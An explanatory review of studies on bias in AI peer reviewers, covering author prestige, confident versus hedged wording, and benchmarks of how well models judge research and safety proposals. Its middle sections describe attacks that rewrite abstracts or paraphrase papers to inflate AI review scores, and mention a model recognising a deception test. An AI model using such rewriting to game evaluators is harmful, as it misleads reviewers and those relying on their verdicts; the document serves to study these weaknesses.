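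Macharla Vasu and colleagues highlight that QwQ 32B changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when the papers came from a strong institution. That figure alone greatly overstates the role of prestige, because 17.5% also changed when the papers came from a weak institution. Most of those papers gained from having an author line at all, and only the difference of 4.0 percentage points is due to the stronger affiliation. The percentages are consistent with groups of 126 papers, which would mean 27 papers changed with a strong institution and 22 with a weak one.

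The DeepSeek models reacted the other way. Adding any author, even one from a strong institution, lowered the scores of more papers than it raised. Comparing named papers with anonymous ones therefore mixes the effect of prestige with the effect of having a name on the paper. To measure prestige, the evaluator has to compare a strong name with a weak one. Hiding names from an automated reviewer may also shift the whole distribution of scores, so an old cut-off may accept a different share of papers.

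The differences of 2 to 7 points are not trivial, and all eight are in the same direction. But each amounts to only three to nine papers if the groups had 126 papers each. The acceptance threshold is also uncertain, because the researchers wanted to imitate ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% but describe the cut-off as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings, which would mean accepting about two-thirds of papers. The share of decisions that would change at a real conference could be quite different.

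### Publication records and seniority

Publication record was a stronger cue than affiliation. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues described the author as having either 100 top-tier publications or none, GPT-4o mini gave the well-published author the higher hard rating for 42.9% of accepted papers from strong institutions and 52.4% of those from weak ones. It never gave the author with no publications the higher rating in either group. The effect was also strong in QwQ 32B and Mistral Small, but much weaker in Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it ranged from 6% to 14% across all groups.

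Describing the author as a senior principal investigator instead of an undergraduate had a similar effect on some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite preferred the senior author for 40% to 48% of papers, depending on the group, and the undergraduate for at most 6%. Seniority had little effect on Llama 3.1 70B. With Mistral Small, seniority had a larger effect when the institution was weak, so it may partly make up for a lack of institutional prestige. Among rejected papers, the senior author won 44.4% of comparisons at weak institutions and 22.2% at strong ones.

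These contrasts are more extreme than the one between universities, since few real author lines include "0 top-tier publications". The numbers therefore don't establish that a realistic difference in publication record matters more than a realistic difference in affiliation. But they are a reason for concern about applications and grant proposals, where the reviewer usually sees the record and the gap between an established researcher and a newcomer can be about this wide.

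### How the models justified their ratings

Some reviews refer openly to the author's institution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite treated weak affiliations as a possible sign of too few resources, and once rated a paper on self-driving cars 6 under the University of Lagos and 8 under Peking University. Its reviews never mentioned the strong institutions, but QwQ 32B's often did, with remarks such as "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

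QwQ also wrote about avoiding the bias and then gave a lower rating. In one review it wrote that it did not recognise Dong A University in Vietnam as a top institution, added that this "shouldn't bias the review", and gave the paper a 6, compared with a 7 when the same paper was attributed to MIT. In a few cases it rated the paper higher under the less prestigious institution. For example, it wrote that a paper attributed to Savannah State might be the authors' first major submission and rated it above the MIT version.

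These remarks show that a model's statement that it will ignore affiliation is poor evidence that it has done so. They don't prove what caused any single score, because a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its rating. Prestige may also affect a model's confidence rating. The prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in its own review, and QwQ sometimes justified a high rating by citing the author's MIT affiliation. If an editor gives confident reviews more weight, affiliation can influence the decision through both the score and the weight it receives.

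### Ten papers and 402,500 answers

The audit by Howell and colleagues used far fewer papers but collected far more model outputs. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and combined each with 40 invented names and four universities, two elite and two less prestigious ones nearby. GPT-4o mini answered five prompts about each combination, 50 times each. In two prompts it acted as an editor, who scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. In the other three it acted as a specialist reviewer, who scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. Including 500 anonymous runs per prompt, the audit produced 402,500 answers. They also had to reword the titles and abstracts, because the model had recognised who really wrote six of the papers.

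In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Howell and colleagues reported a strong and consistent bias and called affiliation decisive. The August 2026 revision has nearly the same data but supports a more modest conclusion.

| Effect of a less prestigious university | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Reviewer's quality score | −0.6% | −0.6% |
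| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points (standard error 0.01) | +0.5 points (standard error 0.26) |

The estimated effect on rejection is the same in both versions, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 26 times larger in the revision because the researchers grouped the answers differently. Answers that share an author name or a university are not independent, so the calculation has to treat them as clusters. The first version clustered them by name and by university, which is unreliable with only four universities and produced an implausibly small standard error. The revision clusters them only by name.

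With the larger error, the effect on rejection is just significant (p = 0.045), and correcting for the five outcomes the researchers tested would raise the p-value above the usual 5% limit. The effect also comes almost entirely from the three biology papers, and even for biology it isn't significant by itself. The estimate for the physical and social sciences is practically zero.

The evidence for the lower quality scores is much stronger. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the editor's penalty remained statistically significant in all three fields, but the reviewer's did so only in the physical sciences. Both penalties are small. The editor's scores averaged 82.5 for elite universities and 81.7 for the others, and the reviewer's averaged 72.4 and 72.0. These gaps are about 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations of the scores. They still count as bias under the same-text standard,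 but the fair-weight standard might allow them, since even the accurate reader in the earlier worked example could justify a bonus of 0.06. This comparison is rough because the units aren't quite the same.

The first version also claimed that showing any author's identity cut rejections by about 25%. According to the revision, the rejection rate was 8.2% for anonymous runs and 6.7% for named ones. This difference is not significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.22), because there were only 500 anonymous runs. It is significant in the regression, but the regression's estimate of uncertainty is doubtful because all the anonymous runs share a single "name".

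One combined effect remained significant after the correction. The gap in the chance of rejection between less prestigious and elite universities was 1.6 points larger for women than for men. An audit that varies only affiliation would miss a penalty that falls mainly on one group.

The rate of desk rejection, where an editor turns a paper away without review, was 10% whatever the affiliation, and all of these rejections were in biology. One would expect this if the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and the other nine almost never. The result shows that a status cue can have little effect when a decision isn't close. Repeating the prompt 80,000 times gives a precise answer about those ten papers but reveals little about other papers, especially those near the threshold. For most purposes, 200 papers with a few runs each would be more informative than ten papers with thousands.

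### What a model assumes about a university

Howell and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by having another model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent academic careers. They gave it 1,600 combinations of name, university and field, and it wrote five CVs for each. The invented professors at prestigious universities had 39 publications on average, compared with 15 for those at other universities. Their odds of having tenure were also about 26 times as high, whereas in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. All but 87 of the 8,000 invented professors had a doctorate from a prestigious university.

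Howell and colleagues conclude that the model learned exaggerated beliefs about prestige from its training data, but their prompts weaken that conclusion. The prompts labeled each university's prestige and asked the model to choose a doctoral university and realistic citation figures to match that level. A model following these instructions would produce a gap even if it had learned nothing about the universities. The test also used a different model from the one that reviewed the papers, so the imagined careers can't directly explain the review scores.

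A better version would name the university without describing it and compare the invented careers with real data on its staff. If the same model also reviewed papers, the researchers could test the proposed cause by checking whether the universities with the most inflated careers also got the largest bonus. The comparison with real data would also help with the fair-weight standard, because it would show whether the model's expectations about an institution are roughly right.

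### What a famous name is worth in economics

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the effect of status with the effect of quality. They gave GPT-4o mini 30 economics papers: nine from top-five journals, nine from mid-tier journals, nine from low-ranked journals and three written by AI. Each paper appeared under 30 names, including those of leading economists, and each name appeared with each of nine universities and with none. With an anonymous copy of each paper, there were 9,030 submissions. The model evaluated each one three times, for a total of 27,090 evaluations.

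The model rated papers from 0 to 10 on whether they should get past a top journal's editor. A Harvard affiliation added 0.21 points compared with no affiliation, and a leading economist's name added 0.38 points compared with a lower-ranked economist's. By contrast, papers from mid-tier journals scored 3.84 points higher than those from low-ranked ones, and papers from top-five journals 3.99 points higher. The text affected the model's ratings far more than the author did.

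The scores of papers from mid-tier and top-five journals differed by only about 0.16 points, less than the value of a Harvard affiliation. The model also scored the three AI-written papers about as highly as the ones from top-five journals. Status had a small effect overall, but it was large enough to reorder the good papers because the model barely distinguished between them. Status could also reorder a shortlist of safety proposals, where the weak ones are already gone and the reviewer can hardly tell the rest apart.

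When the model had to recommend a decision, papers from Harvard, MIT or the London School of Economics were about 2 percentage points more likely to receive an acceptance or a request for very minor revision than those with no affiliation. The researchers then used a stricter prompt, which listed a top journal's standards and mentioned that papers by well-known authors or from prestigious institutions tend to receive more attention and scrutiny. Acceptances of top-five papers fell from about 30% to 12%, but papers from Harvard and MIT kept their 2-point advantage, which was now larger relative to the number of acceptances. This was a weak test of whether instructions help, because the sentence about prestige describes how journals work and doesn't clearly tell the model to ignore the author.

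Anonymous papers scored 0.73 points lower than papers by the lower-ranked economists. This difference is large but uncertain, because only 30 papers were anonymous. In the audit, prestigious affiliations also raised predictions of citations, tenure and Nobel prizes. Not all of this is bias. Affiliation predicted citations in Uchida's study of conference submissions, so a forecast that takes it into account may be more accurate. A reviewer should get credit for using affiliation only when the task is to forecast outcomes, not when it is to judge the paper.

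In a later version of the paper, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) extended the test beyond GPT to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 8,910 evaluations. According to their introduction, all four models favoured prominent institutions such as MIT and three favoured well-known authors, but their abstract lists only GPT, Gemma and Llama as biased. The bias therefore appears in models from several companies, although the evidence about Claude is less clear.

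### Abstracts, famous scientists and weaker results

A reviewer that sees only an abstract has less evidence about quality, so the author's identity could affect its judgment more. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology on ten criteria of scientific and writing quality.

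In two experiments with 500 abstracts, the researchers added an invented CV for the first author, impressive in one and unimpressive in the other. These experiments tested how a model uses information in the prompt. In a third experiment, with 1,000 abstracts, they attributed the abstracts to real, famous scientists, 20 per field. The prompt did not describe the scientists' achievements, so any effect had to come from the model's training.

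Author information systematically raised some scores and lowered others, with a similar pattern across the five fields. It affected the smaller models less than the larger ones. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that greater knowledge may make a model more vulnerable, which is plausible for famous names, since a scientist's reputation can't influence a model that has no information about it. But four models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences in training. The study also assigned the famous names to random abstracts within each field, so a well-informed model might detect a mismatch between scientist and topic and lower the score for reasons unrelated to prestige.

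Other researchers have found weaker effects. Daniel von Wedel and colleagues tested a language model on medical abstracts in 2024 and found differences between institutional tiers that Sajeva and Merialdo describe as modest. In *JMIR AI*, Selena Ming Shen and colleagues evaluated language models as reviewers of transplantation research. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that affiliation bias can be weak or statistically insignificant, particularly in open-source models. This fits their own results for hard ratings, where Llama 3.1 8B and 70B almost never changed a score.

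A finding that names have no effect on the model's scores needs as much scrutiny as a finding that they do. Before treating it as a good sign, the evaluator should check that the scores respond to real differences in quality.

### Current models and safety papers

All the models named in these audits were released by spring 2025, and most were small or cheap even then. The audit results are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. A better model may read a paper more accurately and so have less need to rely on reputation, but it also has more information about which researchers and laboratories are famous. The older results don't show which of these differences matters more.

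The older results show that an audit of one model can't replace an audit of another. For accepted papers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the net advantage of strong institutions in hard ratings ranged from 0.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 17.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Anyone who changes the model behind an automated reviewer, even to a newer version from the same developer, needs to repeat the test.

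The same study has the only results from these audits that are close to safety research. One of its 21 sub-fields combines alignment, fairness, safety and privacy. In that sub-field, strong institutions had an average advantage of 6.9 percentage points across the nine models, and seven of the nine favoured them. The paper labels such figures as win rates, but they match the differences between strong and weak wins in the main results. The average advantage over all sub-fields was similar, at about 7.2 points. For interpretability, which studies how models work internally and overlaps with safety, it was 5.9 points.

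Each sub-field had only twelve papers, so differences between these numbers mean little, and some of the twelve may have been about privacy or fairness rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the result is a reason to expect the bias in reviews of safety papers until someone shows otherwise.

These audits compared only universities and research institutes, but company names may matter more, since they had the largest estimated effect on the human reviewers studied by Tomkins and colleagues. An audit for safety research should attribute the same paper in turn to a leading AI company, a little-known non-profit and an independent researcher, and it should test research proposals as well as finished papers.

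## Measuring the effect of confident framing

Confident framing needs its own audit because hiding a paper's authors doesn't change its tone. This audit is harder to build than one for affiliations, which can replace "MIT" with "Savannah State" without changing the research. Editing a paper's tone can also change what it claims, as when "may reduce" becomes "reduces".

### Changing the wording and nothing else

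Linguists call words such as "may", "suggests" and "likely" *hedges* because they lower an author's commitment to a statement, and call words that raise it, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", *boosters*. A fair audit varies only hedges, boosters and similar emphasis, and keeps the claims, data and limitations fixed. Here is an invented safety abstract in two versions, with the changes in bold. The "probe" is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

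| Cautious version | Confident version |
|---|---|
| Our probe **appears to detect** some of the lies that we instructed a model to tell. | Our probe **clearly detects** some of the lies that we instructed a model to tell. |
| It **seemed to flag** 91 of 100 lies and 6 of 100 honest answers. | It **flagged fully** 91 of 100 lies and **only** 6 of 100 honest answers. |
| We **tentatively suggest** testing it on other models. | We **strongly recommend** testing it on other models. |
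| We used one model, which lied only on instruction, so we do not know whether the probe would catch other lies. | We used one model, which lied only on instruction, so we do not know whether the probe would catch other lies. |

Both versions include the same counts, proposed next step and disclosed limitation. The hedges in the first two rows add no information, since the counts already show that the probe caught some lies. But if an editor wrote "Our probe detects lying in language models", the sentence would no longer be limited to one model and to lies told on instruction, and a reviewer would be right to judge this broader claim differently. Deleting the last row would also change the substance, because it would remove the limitation.

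People should check that both versions of a text have the same meaning. They can give each version to different readers and ask what the researchers tested and found, where the result applies and what remains unknown. If the answers differ, the pair is unsuitable. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026), human evaluators confirmed that the reworded passages kept their meaning, yet the rewording consistently raised AI review scores.

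Automatic checks can miss small but important changes. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite whole papers in a confident and a hedged style, and software to compare the rewrites with the originals. The confident versions had an average similarity of 0.999 out of 1. But in one of the published examples, the statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content became the statement that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a finding. Changing one verb has little effect on a similarity score averaged over a whole paper.

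### What a hedge can tell the reader

The third row of the invented abstract is a harder case, because "tentatively" may reflect real doubt. An honest hedge gives the reviewer some information that the authors have but the paper leaves out. Under the fair-weight standard, a reviewer could therefore justify marking a hedged claim down a little, just as it could justify a small bonus for a laboratory with a good record.

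Authors can easily change their wording, but a track record takes years to build. Once they learn that a reviewer rewards confidence, they can all write confidently, and tone stops being informative. Authors who keep reporting their doubts are then at a disadvantage.

Rewarding confident framing is riskier in safety research than in most fields, because an overly optimistic result can lead to the release of a dangerous system. Suppose a team finds no deception in a model but suspects that the model recognised the test. That suspicion may matter more than the result, and readers can't infer it from the data if the team leaves it out. A reviewer that penalises stated doubt makes the evidence for safety look stronger than the researchers believe it is.

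### The penalty for sounding unsure

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) tested AI judges on short answers that people can check for correctness. Five models marked the answers against a reference, both in plain wording and with common expressions of certainty or uncertainty added. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 90.1% when they sounded certain and 47.8% when they sounded unsure. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they sounded unsure, so tone affected its verdicts on both right and wrong answers, whereas human judges went by correctness.

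The larger Llama 3 70B was much steadier, accepting 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8% of the same correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that larger models generally reacted less. The judge models they tested are now old, and marking a one-line answer against a reference is much easier than reviewing a paper, so the result does not show whether newer models have the same fault when reviewing research.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues, whose group also ran the broad affiliation audit, measured the effect of confident framing using 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Six AI reviewers rated confident, hedged and original versions of each paper from 1 to 10, without seeing the authors' names.

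| Reviewer | Confident version higher / hedged version higher / tie (%) | Mean score: hedged / original / confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 / 8 / 72 | 3.48 / 3.55 / 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 6 / 54 | 4.17 / 4.68 / 4.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 / 27 / 37 | 4.52 / 5.29 / 4.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 / 9 / 39 | 6.73 / 7.12 / 7.24 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36 / 10 / 55 | 7.71 / 8.02 / 8.02 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 / 19 / 26 | 5.34 / 6.28 / 6.12 |

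All six reviewers favoured the confident version, which won 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. The average gap ranged from 0.14 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.78 for GLM 4.7. In the group's earlier audit, the rough estimate for the effect of a strong affiliation was at most about 0.18 points. The two audits used different models, but tone can probably matter at least as much as affiliation.

Every reviewer scored the hedged version below the original, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly above the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident version significantly below the original. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers penalize hedging than that they reward confidence.

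This is partly because of how much each rewrite changed the hedging. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. At those rates, an 8,000-word paper would have about 12 hedges in the original and 109 in the hedged version. Few authors hedge this much, so the gaps in the table probably overstate the effect of ordinary differences in caution. There was also much less room to remove hedges than to add them.

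Macharla Vasu and colleagues then changed hedges and boosters separately for three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three. Removing the added boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the hedged papers lowered scores further. The last result may simply reflect awkward prose, since a program inserted the words by rule and a text full of both "may" and "clearly" reads badly. Still, the results agree with those for short answers, where sounding unsure lowered scores a lot but sounding certain didn't raise them.

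The reviewers found the hedged papers harder to read, and all six also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. The second result is more worrying, because none of those marks should depend on tone. The same study tested whether reviewers prefer native-sounding English, which mainly affected the marks for clarity and had no consistent effect on the overall rating.

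The number of decisions that changed depended on where a model's scores fell relative to the acceptance threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 4.5, between Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the two versions. For 21.0% of the papers, Sonnet accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% it accepted only the hedged version. Gemma and Qwen also preferred the confident papers, but they accepted nearly everything, so almost none of their decisions changed.

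Agreeing with human reviewers did not keep a model from favoring confident wording. The researchers compared three of the six models with human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human scores, closer than one human reviewer came to the others, and it also had the most lopsided preference for confident wording of the six.

Tone can also matter inside the review, if one model writes a critique and another turns it into a score. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, removed the scores from critiques that two versions of Claude Opus had written about the same 79 papers, and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the critiques alone. The share of papers it rated on the accept side was 35 percentage points lower when it read the newer version's critiques. When the critiques were rewritten to remove the evaluative wording but keep every technical point, the difference was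 24 points. Up to a third of the effect may therefore have come from the critiques' tone, if the rewrite lost no technical content.

### Appeals to authority

An author can also gain credibility by association, for example by mentioning that a famous laboratory uses the same method. The closest evidence concerns the affiliations listed in the author line. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with well-known universities or companies, and the share of positive ratings rose from 36.8% to about 41%. Later audits found similar affiliation effects.

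None of the experiments above varied appeals to authority within the text. An evaluator could do so by writing "we follow the protocol of a leading laboratory" in one version of a paper and "we follow an established protocol" in another, while keeping the citation and the description of the protocol the same. This test would be especially useful for safety papers, which often build on methods or models from a few companies.

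### The abstract-rewriting study

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far changing only the abstract could raise a paper's AI review scores. The study used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, 40 written by people and 40 by AI systems, and 20 articles from *Nature Communications*. A program generated alternative abstracts and searched for ones that an AI reviewer rated higher. The reviewer then rated each paper eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the new one. The researchers ran the whole experiment with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT 5.4 Mini.

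A rewrite counted as a success if it raised a paper's average rating by a statistically significant amount. With the best of three kinds of rewriting, this happened for about 38% of the rejected papers. Ratings of those papers rose by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

These averages cover only the successes. If the other 62% of papers' scores had not changed, the overall average would be about 0.50 points for Gemini and 0.33 for GPT. Counting only successes also exaggerates the gain, because a paper is more likely to pass the test when luck adds to a real improvement.

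The 38% is well above chance, since three attempts, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would produce at most 15% by luck. The study also reports that ratings rose by some amount for more than 60% of papers, but that figure is little evidence of an effect. If the abstract made no difference, the original and its three rewrites would be equally likely to get the highest average, so at least one rewrite would beat the original in up to 75% of cases.

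The study doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording. One kind of rewriting had to preserve the abstract's exact meaning, another could restructure the abstract as long as it stayed faithful to the paper, and the third overstated the contribution. Faithful restructuring, rather than overstatement, worked best, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation. The check that rewriting preserved meaning was also weak, because it covered only the strictest kind and relied on a language model instead of people. The result is best read as the combined effect of several stylistic changes, some of which altered what the abstract claimed.

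Even so, marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation, similar to the pattern in the 504 papers. The effect was weaker for the longer journal articles, where the abstract made up about 1.5% of the text, compared with 3.5% in the shorter papers. Li and colleagues succeeded with 20% of the journal articles when Gemini reviewed them and 5% (one article) when GPT did.

The effect of framing also seems to have a limit. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) changed how whole papers were presented but not their evidence. They found AI reviewers easier to impress than to convince, and the gains from presentation levelled off where a paper had real gaps in its experiments.

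### What happens to authors who disclose limitations

Unlike a hedge, a limitations section names a specific gap. Disclosing that gap could still hurt the authors if the reviewer copies it into its list of weaknesses and lowers the score. Ye and colleagues found that AI reviews matched authors' disclosed limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Authors could exploit this. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that authors sometimes present minor weaknesses and avoid deeper flaws to reduce the risk of rejection. A reviewer that repeats their list would miss the deeper flaws.

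Reviewers can repeat a paper's stated limitations without penalizing it for them, and the best recent test found no penalty. Guo took 21 public papers and deleted their statements of limitations and negative results. As a control, he deleted the same amount of background text from another copy of each paper. The reviewers, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, estimated where each paper ranked among all submissions. Without these statements, the papers ranked an average of 1.1 percentile points lower with the GPT models and 1.4 points lower with Claude. Neither difference is statistically significant. Claude placed the same four papers on the accept side both times.

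Newer Claude models may even give papers credit for candour. Models from Opus 5 on listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews in Guo's main sample, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. In 50% to 79% of their reviews, GPT models objected that a paper's claims went beyond its evidence, which might counteract confident framing.

Together, the studies suggest that scattered hedges hurt a paper's review more than a clear statement of what the authors don't know. This is encouraging for safety research, because its readers most need to know the specific gaps. But Guo tested newer models than Macharla Vasu and colleagues did, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same models. His 21 papers also contained only the limitations their authors were willing to disclose. Admitting a limitation that undermines a paper's main conclusion could still hurt its review badly,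 and sometimes that would be justified.

### Where AI reviewers look for weaknesses

Much of a paper's framing is in its opening pages, which explain why the problem matters and what the approach achieves. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that AI reviewers almost never criticise those pages, whereas human reviewers often dispute the framing.

The researchers had four recent GPT and Claude models review papers with long appendices, and traced each criticism to the part of the paper it came from. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the AI criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix. The figure for human reviews from 2020 to 2023, before AI assistance was likely to affect many of them, was 8.4%. Older models used appendices less than the recent ones did, and GPT-5 drew fewer than 30% of its criticisms from them.

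The AI criticisms mostly concerned technical details, such as mismatches between the appendix and the main text, or missing significance tests. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) similarly found that AI reviewers were especially likely to complain about weak comparisons with baselines. Many such complaints are valid, and catching an error on page 25 is useful because human reviewers rarely read that far.

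In a safety paper, however, the step that most needs a challenge may be in the opening pages. A paper might argue that a model that is honest in a trivia game will also be honest about its own plans, and a reviewer could check every number in the appendix without questioning that argument. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure scores, so their result doesn't prove that an unchallenged introduction raises the rating. They also relied on a language model to trace the criticisms, and the human and AI reviews they compared were of different papers from different years. But the gap between 8.4% and 62% is too large for modest errors from these methods to explain.

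### How often unsound proposals get through

Tone has the most influence when a reviewer can't tell good work from bad. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models could tell good research proposals from bad ones. The proposals were plans extracted from 1,099 ICLR submissions, with the results removed. The conference's reviewers had rated 458 of the papers low for soundness and 641 high. The models judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

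Under an ordinary prompt, the models approved most of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt told them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless the idea and design were clearly strong. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
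| Difference between the two (points) | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| Share of approved proposals that are unsound | 37% | 28% |

The strict prompt removed most of the false approvals but also rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals hardly changed, so on average the models became harsher without getting better at telling them apart. The ordinary prompt barely improved the quality of the pool: 37% of the approved proposals were unsound, compared with 42% before filtering.

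The averages don't show the large differences between models. GPT-5.4 was among the best under the ordinary prompt, rejecting 64.6% of the unsound proposals and approving 74.6% of the sound ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected everything. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, rejecting 72.2% of the unsound proposals, up from 28.2%, although its approval of sound ones fell from 97.2% to 66.4%.

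The labels are imperfect because they come from the conference's reviewers, who had seen full papers with results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study doesn't show how well people would do the same task. The models date from before the second half of 2026, so the strongest current ones may do better.

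GPT-5.4 could detect severe flaws in a plan. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the models missed the subtler flaws in real submissions. In a safety proposal, one might be a deception test that the model can easily recognise as a test. If the reviewer doesn't notice the flaw, an author who leaves it out faces no objection, while one who mentions it is relying on the reviewer to treat candour fairly.

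## Testing how well AI judges safety proposals

SoundnessBench drew its proposals from machine learning in general, while *TASTE* (the AI Safety Taste Evaluation) covers safety research. A model reads two short proposals and predicts which one an experienced safety researcher preferred. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported results for 19 models, and most did about as well as a coin toss. This matters for prestige bias because a reviewer that can hardly tell which of two proposals is better may rely more on the authors' standing.

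### Writing the proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in safety research. Researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety laboratory) and the UK's AI Security Institute had written them. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred questions that might have prompted it. One was what research would help a team whose defences score well in tests but fail against new kinds of attack after release. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45.

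For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals, and a grader running on the same model kept 20. An AI agent, with some human feedback, then picked three of the 20. It looked for variety and used resemblance to one of the 93 human proposals as a rough sign of quality. Finally, the model expanded and compressed each proposal ten times, and an AI judge chose the best version. Each of the 135 finished proposals is about 280 words long and sets out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

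One model wrote all the proposals, so a judge's preference for AI prose doesn't help it compare two of them. The model was also told not to sound "sales-y" or overconfident, so the proposals probably differ little in tone. But the filtering removed many proposals that a language model could easily recognise as weak, so TASTE may understate how well a model would sort unfiltered proposals.

### Ten researchers and their disagreements

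The raters were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, recruited through MATS and Constellation, an independent safety research centre. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical language model's idea, 3 a research fellow's and 5 an experienced full-time researcher's. Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were a 5. The raters also stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

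They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals. Then they spent an hour discussing the batch with a partner and revised their scores. That comes to about ten minutes per proposal.

The researchers' solo judgements were close to useless as a standard. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers in the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements held with strong confidence and stayed near or below 50% for the rest. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the discussion contributed something that averaging didn't. Partners merely persuading each other can't explain the increase, because each researcher's judgements were always compared with those of the other pair.

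Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 of these disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability (how feasible a project is) and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, and ignorance of relevant earlier work for 9%. Two competent people may weigh importance and feasibility differently for years, even after a short conversation has cleared up any misreading.

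To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but a few proposals dominated them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final test has 92 pairs and 50 different proposals. The proposals answer different questions in 74 pairs and the same question in 18.

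For many pairs of proposals, no second researcher had scored both. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from someone outside the original discussion pair and checked which was higher. The higher-scoring proposal was the correct answer in 77% of 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs were tied. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83%.

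The 77% figure comes from cases that someone found clear after an hour of discussion, so it is much too high as an estimate of how often two busy reviewers would agree about ordinary proposals.

### The models' scores

Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating question, and its verdict on each pair was the average of its answers. Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test at the time, got 60% right. Kimi K3 got 59%, Opus 5 got 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The 19 models averaged 52%.

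These scores are imprecise because there are so few pairs. The standard error of a score p over n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 points for a score of 60% on 92 pairs. The 95% interval extends roughly twice that in each direction, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was also picked out afterwards as the top scorer, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The models' answers are not independent, which makes such a high score by luck somewhat less likely, but 60% by itself is weak evidence of skill.

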